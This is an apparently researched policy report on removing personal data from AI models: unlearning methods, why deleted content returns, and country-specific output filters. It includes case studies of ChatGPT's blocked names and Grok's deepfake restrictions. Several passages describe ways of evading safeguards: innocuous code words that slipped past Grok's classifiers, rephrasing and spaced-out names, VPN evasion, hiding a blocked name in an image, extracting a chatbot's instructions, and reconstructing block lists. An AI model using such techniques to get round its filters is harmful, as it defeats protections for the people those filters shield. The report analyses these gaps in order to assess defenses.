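Lawyers and technologists widely consider full retraining the method that best satisfies the GDPR, according to *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a review of legal and technical work on correction and erasure. They disagree about whether a person can demand it. Juliussen and colleagues, cited in the review, argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. CNIL accepts that a developer may in principle refuse a request because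 of the cost of retraining.

CNIL's position is easier to defend for a single request, because spending hundreds of millions of dollars to remove one old conviction is hard to call proportionate. Developers regularly replace their models, and leaving the report out of the next one costs little. But the conviction stays in the current model until the developer retires it, so the accountant has to wait.

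### Retraining only one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for exact deletion. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the item. The developer can save more time by training each model on its shard one slice at a time and storing a copy of the weights before each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy stored before the model was trained on the item.

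The saving depends on how many requests arrive. With S shards, a randomly placed request misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and r requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^r. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/S)^r. For 20 shards, this gives:

| Requests in one batch | Expected share of shards to retrain |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | about 64% |
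| 60 | about 95% |

This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. Retraining for each request as it arrives takes even more computing, because retraining one shard 20 times takes about as much as training the whole system, before counting the savings from slicing.

One person's request can also affect several shards. If ten copies of the trial report are scattered at random across 20 shards, the developer should expect to retrain about eight of them. If an AI developer received as many requests as Google's 47,000 a month, it would need roughly 900,000 shards to keep monthly retraining at 5%. Each shard would hold far too little text to train a useful language model.

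Accuracy falls well before that point. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each. Unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a trained model reduced that drop to about two points, but sharding can't remove anything the starting model had learned.

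More recent results on small datasets look better. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 200 shards cut the retraining time for one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03 on forestry data, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. But sorting records into a few categories needs much less data than writing fluent text. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models because the developer would have to store many copies of the weights and run every shard's model for each answer.

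Bourtoule and colleagues imagined a scenario close to the problem of conflicting national demands, in which a company operates in several jurisdictions and some users are much more likely than others to ask for deletion. If the company places users' data according to that likelihood, it has less to retrain. An AI developer could do something similar with its own users' conversations, because it knows which country each account belongs to. Web pages are harder to sort. The accountant lives in Europe, but a developer sorting pages by publisher would put the trial report with the American pages.

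### Replaying the training run

Exact deletion is also possible with a single model if the developer keeps a detailed record of its training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that restores a copy of the weights saved before training reached the first deleted item, then repeats the rest of the run without the deleted data. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the method removed 1,013 of 20,256 training records. The resulting weights all matched those from a separate run in which the records had no influence.

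The replay took 3,136 seconds, about 1.5% less than the original run's 3,183. It saved so little because the developer must restart training from a point before the earliest deleted item. If m items are scattered at random, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1), which is half for one item and 95% for 20. Replay saves more time when all the items came late in training. It can't help with a model whose developer didn't keep the necessary records, and Abdullah X tested it only on single processors, whereas leading models train on many thousands.

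### Fine-tuning a model to forget

Because exact methods require so much computation, most unlearning research on language models concerns approximate methods. The developer starts with the trained model and assembles two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as the trial report, and the retain set is a sample of what it should keep.

Training relies on a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, the loss for that word is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Unlearning raises it on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set, by making this total as small as possible:

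−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to preserving the rest of the model. If λ is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set. This loss has no upper limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after the model stops producing the report. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises agreement with the forget set instead of raising the loss without limit. It usually does less damage but may also remove less.

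In *Operationalising the Right to be Forgotten in LLMs*, Kurt and Afli (2026) propose a two-stage method as a practical way to carry out erasure requests in politically sensitive settings. They first fine-tune the model on harmless material to stabilise its general abilities, then train it against the sensitive patterns, changing only some of its layers. On a standard unlearning benchmark, this suppressed the target content with little effect on factual accuracy or fluency. But they tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a still smaller version of it, and the results were worse on the smaller one. They also measured the models' output, which isn't enough to show that the content had been removed from the weights.

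Another method falls between these and full retraining. *IDSISA* (2026) describes work by Koloskova and colleagues, who add random noise while fine-tuning the model on the data to be kept. This gives a mathematical guarantee about the deletion without using shards, but the guarantee is statistical and weaker than that of retraining.

### Editing a stored fact

Direct editing assumes that a fact depends mainly on a small part of the weights. The developer finds the parts that most affect the answer to a question such as "What was this person convicted of?" It then calculates a small change that produces a different answer and checks that answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

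The developer also has to choose the new answer. If it is that the court acquitted the accountant, the developer has replaced a true statement with a false one. A reply that no information is available would be safer. The developer should also test the question in reverse, because a model that no longer mentions the fraud when asked about the accountant may still give the accountant's name when asked who committed the fraud.

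In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) doubt the assumption that a fact is stored only in the weights an edit changes. If the fact is spread more widely, some of it remains after the edit and may come back later.

### Three hundred requests in a row

Most studies test deleting everything at once, but real requests arrive over time. In an early study, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), passages removed one after another stayed forgotten, and later ones took less training to remove. Longer tests have had worse results. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, explain that each round of fine-tuning costs money and makes the model somewhat less capable, and that one deletion can interfere with another.

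Xu, Du and colleagues ran one of the longest tests. They generated 600 artificial items containing personal information, copyrighted text or harmful content such as rumours, and trained open models on them. They then deleted items in up to 300 successive requests and compared each resulting model with one that had never trained on the deleted items. A score of 1 means the two models performed alike. The table shows scores after 300 requests and the percentage of school mathematics problems each model solved.

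| Method | Llama-3-8B: deleted items | Llama-3-8B: kept items | Llama-3-8B: maths | Qwen3-14B: deleted items | Qwen3-14B: kept items | Qwen3-14B: maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never trained on the deleted items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.8% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| PISCES (direct editing) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.6% |
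| NPO with a retain term | 0.59 | 0.60 | 53.0% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 73.1% |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 74.3% |

A zero for deleted items can mean that the model still retains them or that it does much worse on them than a model that never saw them. Gradient ascent scored zero because it had ruined both models. PISCES scored zero on both after only 60 requests.

FIT, the researchers' own method, held up much better. It skips material that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler methods for items that affect the model more strongly, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. Even so, the larger model lost about ten points in mathematics. The test was also easier than a real case in one respect, because the researchers had added the artificial facts shortly before removing them. A model may have learned about a real conviction from many pages during its main training.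 Real requests can also arrive quickly, as Google receives 300 delisting requests in less than five hours.

### Deleted content that comes back

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examined whether unlearned material is gone or only hidden. The researchers made Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests, then trained it briefly on the same text. The table gives the model's accuracy on that text and on similar text it was supposed to keep.

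| Method | Deleted text: after unlearning | Deleted text: after further training | Kept text: after unlearning | Kept text: after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| NPO, moderate changes | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, moderate changes | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, large changes | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

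The model's recovery on the deleted text is weaker evidence than its recovery on the kept text, because it had just trained on the deleted text and may have learned it again. Moderate gradient ascent had cut accuracy on the kept text from 65.5% to 6.2%, and brief training on other material restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The ability must still have been in the weights, even though the model's answers suggested otherwise. Only changes large enough to destroy the model were permanent.

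The researchers came closest to a lasting, targeted deletion with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the deleted text fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after further training on kept text. Accuracy on the kept text ended about seven percentage points lower than it started. The researchers call this result "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is sensible because the further training did not include the deleted text.

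Developers keep fine-tuning their models after release, which could accidentally undo a deletion. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that small amounts of harmless, loosely related training data can bring back unlearned behaviour. A developer that has deleted the conviction should therefore test for it again after each update.

Compression can have the same effect. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer possible values so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.3, just as it would have been without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that if most changes are smaller than half a rounding step, the compressed model will reproduce the deleted text about as well as if nobody had deleted it.

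How much forgotten material returns after compression depends on the unlearning method and the degree of compression. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), storing each weight in eight bits generally left the results close to those of the uncompressed model. Using four bits, which allow only 16 values, did the most harm. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that four-bit compression raised a model's score for knowledge of supposedly forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, but lowered its score for books.

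Newer deletion methods hold up better. In *KUDA* (2026), deleted material did not consistently return after four-bit or eight-bit compression. In *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor further training on harmless text raised the probability of the deleted answers by more than 0.1 points. Developers therefore seem able to solve the compression problem by choosing the right method, but further training is harder to protect against, at least when it includes the deleted material.

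### Checking that the item is gone

A regulator who orders a deletion will want proof, which Grasshoff and colleagues point out requires the developer to examine the model itself, not just its training files. They found no standard way to verify approximate unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes how a model may pass a test that checks only its single most likely answer, yet still give the deleted information in some of the varied answers that ordinary users receive. Deletion also carries over unevenly between languages, so a test in French is weak evidence of how the model will answer in Arabic.

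Grasshoff and colleagues worry that developers could refuse requests by arguing that they can't identify a particular person within a model, which CNIL acknowledges is difficult. That argument would be weak in the accountant's case, because anyone can ask the model about the accountant by name and see whether it mentions the fraud.

Deletion can expose the person it should protect. Someone who can compare a model's answers before and after unlearning may be able to work out what the developer removed. In some of the studies that Grasshoff and colleagues review, researchers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. If a model can no longer answer questions about one accountant, that gap might also draw unwanted attention to the accountant.

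### Deleting for one country means deleting for all

Because every country uses the same weights, an Irish deletion order carried out by any of these methods would take effect worldwide, even if the order applied only in Europe. The developer could avoid this by keeping a separate model for Europe, but that would be expensive.

The consequences are worse when the demand comes from the third government. If the developer deletes the affair from the weights, that government gets worldwide censorship without any court having to decide whether it was entitled to it. Users elsewhere may never find out, because the model doesn't display a notice about the foreign order. A developer that treats deletion as a normal response to political demands would also struggle to explain why it deletes for one government and not another.

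The side effects of unlearning also reach users in every country. When unlearning lowers a model's mathematics score by ten points, students everywhere get worse help, whoever asked for the deletion. The effects of deletions accumulate in the same weights, so many successful requests from one country can degrade the service in a country with none. Xu, Du and colleagues also consider that someone could submit many requests in order to make a model collapse.

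Deletion is also hard to reverse. If an appeal court overturned the Irish order a year later, the developer could lift a filter the same day, but to restore a deleted fact it would have to train the model on the report again or go back to an old copy of the weights. If it had kept such a copy, it would never have fully complied with the order. Courts therefore have a good reason to require suppression while an appeal is pending and to leave any deletion until the case is over.

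If a developer deletes a conviction from a model that people can download, new users in every country get the altered version, even where no law requires the deletion, but earlier copies still contain the conviction. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and many have built their own models from them. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark", because the person concerned usually doesn't know that they exist. The GDPR requires a developer that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure request, but it can't force someone in another country to delete their copy. A company that only hosts its model needs to update it in just one place.

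### How a model can restate a deleted fact

Even if an item is perfectly deleted from a model's weights, a chatbot with web search can find the newspaper's report and summarise it, because the deletion does not affect the model's ability to read.

The model may also infer the fact from others it can still produce. Suppose the developer deletes every sentence that says the accountant was convicted, but the model can still report that a court convicted the company's chief accountant and that this particular accountant held the job in the year of the fraud. A user who asks about both can combine the answers, and a model that reasons in several steps may combine them without being asked. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests for this kind of indirect route.

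To block these routes by changing the weights, the developer would also have to delete the accountant's job history or the court's verdict. Each further deletion would take true and useful information from readers in every country, and the deletions would soon remove the whole affair, which the accountant never asked for. If the developer only wants to keep the conviction out of answers to searches by name, it would do less damage by checking the answers and the search results, and it would need those checks even after retraining.

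## Can outputs be blocked country by country?

A developer that can't delete the accountant's conviction from its model for Europe alone can still stop its chatbot from mentioning it there. The developer leaves the weights unchanged and puts a refusal layer around the model that applies different rules to users in different countries. This is enough to hide an old conviction from most people who look up a name, but it works much less well against users who try to get around it, as xAI found when it restricted Grok's images in January 2026.

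### From question to answer

Suppose a developer has agreed to leave an accountant's conviction out of its chatbot's answers to searches by name in the EU. A user in Lyon then asks the chatbot whether the accountant is trustworthy.

The system first estimates where the user is, usually from their internet address, which databases match to a country. The developer may also know the country of the account, the payment card or the phone number. These clues can point to different countries, as when a German customer travels to Chicago, so the developer has to decide which one to use. The European delisting case concerned searches made from EU territory, which favours using the internet address.

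The system then looks up the rules for France. The accountant's entry would specify the person, the fact to withhold, the kinds of question the entry covers, and a date for reviewing it.

Next, the system checks the question. It could refuse "What crime did this person commit?", but most questions about the accountant are harmless. If the chatbot searches the web, the system also checks the pages the chatbot fetches. It can discard the newspaper's trial report before the model processes it. This is safer than including the report and instructing the model to ignore part of it.

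The model then writes an answer, and the system checks that too, because the model may have learned about the conviction in training. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model produces it. The developer can hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, which makes users wait, or cut it off when forbidden content appears, which shows users roughly what they are missing. Having the model rewrite the answer avoids revealing this but takes even longer.

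Finally, the system tells the user that a restriction applies, which matters most for political orders. In a privacy case, a notice such as "we have withheld information about this person" can itself do harm by inviting suspicion. The developer could instead put the same general notice on every answer about a private individual in the EU, whether or not it has removed anything.

### Lists, classifiers and instructions

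Developers have three main ways to recognise what a rule forbids, and they can combine them.

| Method | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name list | A program looks for listed names in the text | Fast, predictable and easy to audit | Blocks namesakes and misses descriptions |
| Trained classifier | A second model scores how likely the text is to break a rule | Can recognise meaning as well as exact words | Makes mistakes in both directions |
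| Written instructions | The developer adds text telling the model what to leave out | Quick to change for each country | The model may not follow them |

When forbidden answers are rare, a classifier can block more permitted answers than forbidden ones. Suppose users in France ask ten million questions a day, and 1,000 of the answers would contain information the developer must suppress there. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand permitted answers would block 950 answers correctly and about 10,000 by mistake.

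The developer could do better by running the classifier only on answers that contain a listed name. If 20,000 answers do, including all 1,000 forbidden ones, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would block only 190 of them. But the classifier would never check an answer that refers to someone only as "the company's accountant".

The effect of instructions depends heavily on their wording. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's allegation that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Instructions are also a poor place for a long list of names, because users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its instructions.

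### What the French regulator expects

CNIL treats filters as second best to periodic retraining. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request, and up to three if requests are complex or numerous. If the next model won't be ready by then, the developer can use a filter in the meantime.

If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can respond with a filter alone. The developer must show that the filter is effective and robust, which CNIL takes to mean that users can't circumvent it. Probably no chatbot filter would meet that standard if it were applied literally. A more workable test would be how much effort circumvention takes and how much harm follows.

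CNIL recommends general rules against producing personal data rather than a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. One technique is named entity recognition, in which software finds the names of people, places and organisations so the system can replace them with neutral labels. This protects people who have never made a request, and the developer doesn't have to keep a list of those who have.

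CNIL limits this advice to cases where producing personal data is not the purpose. It suits a tool that summarises insurance claims, where readers rarely need the claimants' names. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people often ask about ministers, authors and footballers. A chatbot's developer could adopt a narrower rule, such as leaving out private individuals' old convictions. That would protect the accountant without a list, but the system would have to determine who counts as private and which convictions still matter.

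If general rules won't work, CNIL accepts a list, provided the developer keeps it secure and tests its effect on outputs.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error message and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter between the model and the user caused the errors.

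Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person to have ChatGPT outputs about him blocked. ChatGPT's outputs had falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. After he threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI hard-coded such blocks to avoid nuisance legal threats.

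That explanation fits Hood better than the others. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but he hadn't sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, but his name caused no error. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and lifted that block. It didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the names.

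The filter was easy to avoid. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* reports that ChatGPT could still write "David Meyer". The filter also didn't affect OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to access its models.

Within ChatGPT, however, the filter blocked a name in any context. A teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Outsiders could also exploit it. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

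A longer list would affect many more bystanders. If a developer blocked 10,000 names, each shared by five people of whom only one had asked for the block, the filter would also block answers about 40,000 people who never asked. Some of them may depend on being found, like the dentist who shares the accountant's name.

The developer can affect fewer people with the same name by matching more than the name. If one namesake in twenty has the same occupation as the person who asked for removal, requiring both to match would cut the number of other people affected from 40,000 to 2,000. Most of those 2,000 would also be unaffected if the filter withheld only the conviction rather than every answer about the person. But each refinement requires the developer to store more information about the people it is trying to protect, and adds another detail that could be matched incorrectly.

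It is unclear whether OpenAI still blocks names this way. OpenAI could keep its promise to people whose erasure requests succeed with a list, a classifier or instructions. More is known about xAI's filters because a court and several regulators have examined them.

### Grok's image restrictions

Users could reach Grok's image tools in three ways, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). They could use the chatbot built into X, mention the @Grok account in a post and get a public reply, or go to a separate Grok app or website.

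On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to X for editing images, including other people's photographs. Within days, users were getting Grok to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact number.

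On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. TechSpot reports that free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing them in the app, and that the separate Grok app hadn't changed. Virginia later argued that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

Governments acted without waiting for a better filter. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Philippines was preparing to follow. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California announced one on 14 January.

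Later that day, X announced two restrictions. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all users, including paying subscribers, and X gave no geographical limit. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", both through the Grok account and in X's chatbot.

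In a country without such a law, a user could no longer have the Grok account edit a colleague's photograph to show them in a bikini, but could apparently still ask for a new image of a real person wearing one. The Record called these rules confusing and said it was unclear what X was preventing. Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) instead described the editing block as applying only where such edits are illegal.

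There is a plausible case for blocking edits worldwide but blocking generated images only in some countries. Editing starts with a photograph of a particular person, who usually hasn't agreed to it, whereas laws on generated swimwear images vary more. But a user may get around the worldwide block by generating a similar image where that is allowed.

The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still open the editing tool through the "Edit image" button on X and on the separate website and app. It also used a free account in California to get images of people in bikinis. That afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) could still edit images without paying.

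These tests show that the subscriber limit had gaps. They are weaker evidence that the geoblock failed, because swimwear images may not be illegal in California. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

### What courts and regulators found later

A Dutch case provided stronger evidence. Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X to stop Grok from undressing people. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that xAI said strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January. On 9 March, the day xAI's lawyers denied in writing that Grok could still produce such material, Offlimits uploaded a single photograph of a real person, and Grok produced a sexualised video without checking for consent.

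On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court decided that this raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards. It also noted that xAI claimed child abuse images were now impossible to generate while arguing that nobody could fully guarantee this. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies had pointed to input filters but failed to show that their measures worked. One successful attempt was enough to refute a claim that failure was impossible, although it doesn't measure how often a filter fails.

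The court banned Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. xAI can't comply by blocking users based on their location, because someone in Texas can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht, and the photograph doesn't show where she lives. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that xAI may not offer the function anywhere in the world. DutchNews.nl (2026) describes the ban more narrowly, as covering only images of people living in the Netherlands that have also spread there.

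The court's summary (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) covers images of people who live in the Netherlands, as well as making and spreading images there. That seems closer to Offlimits' reading, because an image of a Dutch resident is covered even if it never reaches the country. In practice, xAI would have to verify where the person in each photograph lives, obtain their consent or switch the function off for everyone.

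In June, the Canadian commissioner explained how users had got past Grok's filters. Some of xAI's classifiers looked for particular words, such as "child", so users chose innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". xAI told the commissioner that it had blocked sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people through @Grok on 8 January and through the other two routes on 14 January, more than two weeks after it began investigating.

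X reported that violations had since fallen by about half. It didn't give the total, and xAI had no figures for the separate app and website. The commissioner concluded that the companies hadn't shown that their safeguards worked, and he recommended suspending the image tool until they did. The companies refused, but agreed to annual independent audits and quarterly reports. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) notes that the commissioner has no power to compel them.

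Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that Britain's investigation was still open in October, with no provisional decision and a narrower focus on X's duties concerning illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. But Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's geoblock announcement also left out this service, the only one of the three routes to Grok that is outside X.

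Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were misleading because users could still use the separate app and website to make sexualised images of people without their consent. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten its protections.

The EU has meanwhile moved from filtering outputs to banning AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect in early December 2026, while the European Commission was still investigating X. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) questions whether Europe needs the new ban more than it needs to enforce its existing rules.

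### Ways around a country filter

The failures that these reporters, courts and regulators documented happened because users found a route that xAI hadn't covered or wording that its filters missed. Disguised location played little part, and knowing exactly where each user was would not have closed those gaps.

The developer may also misjudge where a user is. A user in Lyon can use a VPN to appear to be in Chicago, and a company that routes its staff's traffic through another country can accidentally make them appear to be there. Users can also share conversations across borders. If an American user sends a friend in France a link to an answer about the accountant, the developer has to check the answer again when the friend opens it.

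How much it matters that users can evade a country block depends on the harm. Few prospective clients will use a VPN to investigate an accountant, and the EU's delisting standard tolerates some evasion. Evasion matters more for a fake sexual image, because one user who gets past the filter can send the image to others.

Rephrased requests are harder to block. A user who can't get the accountant's criminal record may ask who kept the company's books during the fraud, or request the answer as a poem or with the letters of the name spaced out. Even cautious yes-or-no answers can reveal something. If a user asks about each accountant in town and the chatbot recommends all but one to handle a charity's finances, the user may guess why. The developer could block more of these indirect questions, but would also block more harmless ones.

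Filters also have to work in every language that people in a country use. Someone in Lyon may ask in Arabic and write the accountant's name in Arabic script, which a list of French spellings would miss. A classifier can handle several languages but probably makes more mistakes in those with fewer training examples. The developer should therefore choose the rules by the user's location, not by the language of the question.

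The developer's filter may not apply when people use the model through other companies' products, just as OpenAI's name filter did not apply to its API. CNIL expects the developer to give the companies that deploy its model the means to apply such measures. A French bank's chatbot could send the user's country with each question, but the developer would have to trust the bank to report it correctly. If the bank adds its own database of news articles, people who want their data removed from that database have to ask the bank.

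Finally, a block list is itself sensitive, because a leak would show blackmailers who has something to hide. Storing names as scrambled codes offers limited protection, since anyone who obtains the codes can scramble likely names the same way and look for matches. Scrambling also makes misspellings and descriptions harder to catch.

Outsiders may be able to reconstruct part of the list without a leak. CNIL warns that a filter can change the pattern of a system's outputs enough to identify people who have objected. A country filter makes this easier, because the unfiltered answers remain available elsewhere. Someone in France could ask about thousands of people, repeat the questions through an American VPN and look for facts that appear only in the American answers. General rules would reveal less, because the answers would differ for every private person they cover, including people who never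 objected.

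## Should each region get its own version of the model?

A country filter leaves information about the accountant's conviction in the model and tries to block it from the answers. A developer could go further and give Europe a regional version, a model configured or tuned separately for that region. Depending on how the developer makes it, this version may lack the information or only hide it.

### From an instruction to a separate model

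The simplest way to make a regional version is to give the shared model a country-specific instruction, such as to follow the national curriculum and leave out private people's old criminal convictions. The model's weights are the same as everywhere else, so no information has been removed from it.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer adds to a fixed model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two thin tables of numbers and multiplies them to get a correction to one of the model's large tables of weights. The large table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. The developer can keep one copy of the model and load a different adapter for each country.

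Fine-tuning a copy can alter the model more deeply, because further training can change every weight, but the developer then has to store and run a whole model for that region. If the original model had learned about the conviction, the copy probably still contains that information, because training a model not to mention something rarely removes what it learned.

The developer can instead train the shared model without the restricted material, then supply that material through an adapter or a fine-tuned copy in countries that allow it. A European version without the add-on would actually lack information about the criminal conviction, because none of its weights were trained on the trial report. But the developer would have to know before training what each country will forbid, and most removal demands arrive afterwards.

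Switchable modules are parts of the model that the developer sets aside for particular kinds of material from the start of training. Training a model from scratch on files without the forbidden items gives the most complete separation.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared the last four methods by making five versions of a model with 800 million weights. Its adapters and fine-tuned copies used the reversed order. The table adds the plain instruction for comparison.

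| Method | What a restricted version lacks | Training needed for five versions | What the developer stores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Nothing | One run | One model |
| Adapters, reversed order | The restricted material | One run | One model and small add-ons |
| Fine-tuned copies, reversed order | The restricted material | One run | Five models |
| Switchable modules | Most of what the modules learned | One run | One slightly larger model |
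| Separate training | The restricted material | Five runs | Five models |

### What switchable modules can remove

A developer could separate material by country using a method that Roland and colleagues developed to keep dangerous knowledge, such as some virology, away from untrusted users. Their model has a large core and several small modules. When it trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module, which the developer can later switch off.

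Each version's score is the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well, so 0.6 means 60% of the run. On a set of children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, against 0.96 for separately trained models. In one comparison, the modular model scored 0.61 on a topic that had been switched off, while a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. A fairly high score on a removed topic therefore doesn't show that the removal failed, since a model learns a lot about stories in general from stories on other topics.

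With scientific text and computer code, the modular model again came close to the separately trained ones. The researchers then tried to bring back the missing subjects by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages. The modular model was about as resistant to this as models that had never seen the material, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method.

Modules had a clearer advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Removed subjects then scored 0.60 in the modular model but 0.85 with separate training or adapters, because those methods treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text. A developer sorting billions of web pages by national law would certainly miss some, so this difference would matter. Modules also combined better than adapters. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so countries with overlapping bans could share modules.

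The evidence covers only models with up to 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues don't know how the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would affect the separation. The approach also has a legal weakness, because switching off the module can't prove that none of the restricted text's influence remains. In the main experiment, restricted text had a 50% chance of adjusting the core as well as the module.

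Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) offer a firmer guarantee in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text, froze it, and then separately trained seven modules, each on its own collection, such as news, code or academic papers. Training the modules did not change the public part, so removing a module removes everything the model learned from that module's data. With all the modules in place, the average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. Without the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well at unrelated tasks.

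This would suit a music catalogue or a newspaper archive whose licence has expired. It is a clumsy way to remove the record of one conviction, because a European version without the news module would lose every other news report too, and it could still have learned about the accountant from a forum post in the public data. Roland and colleagues mention work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates individual facts for later removal, though at only one model size.

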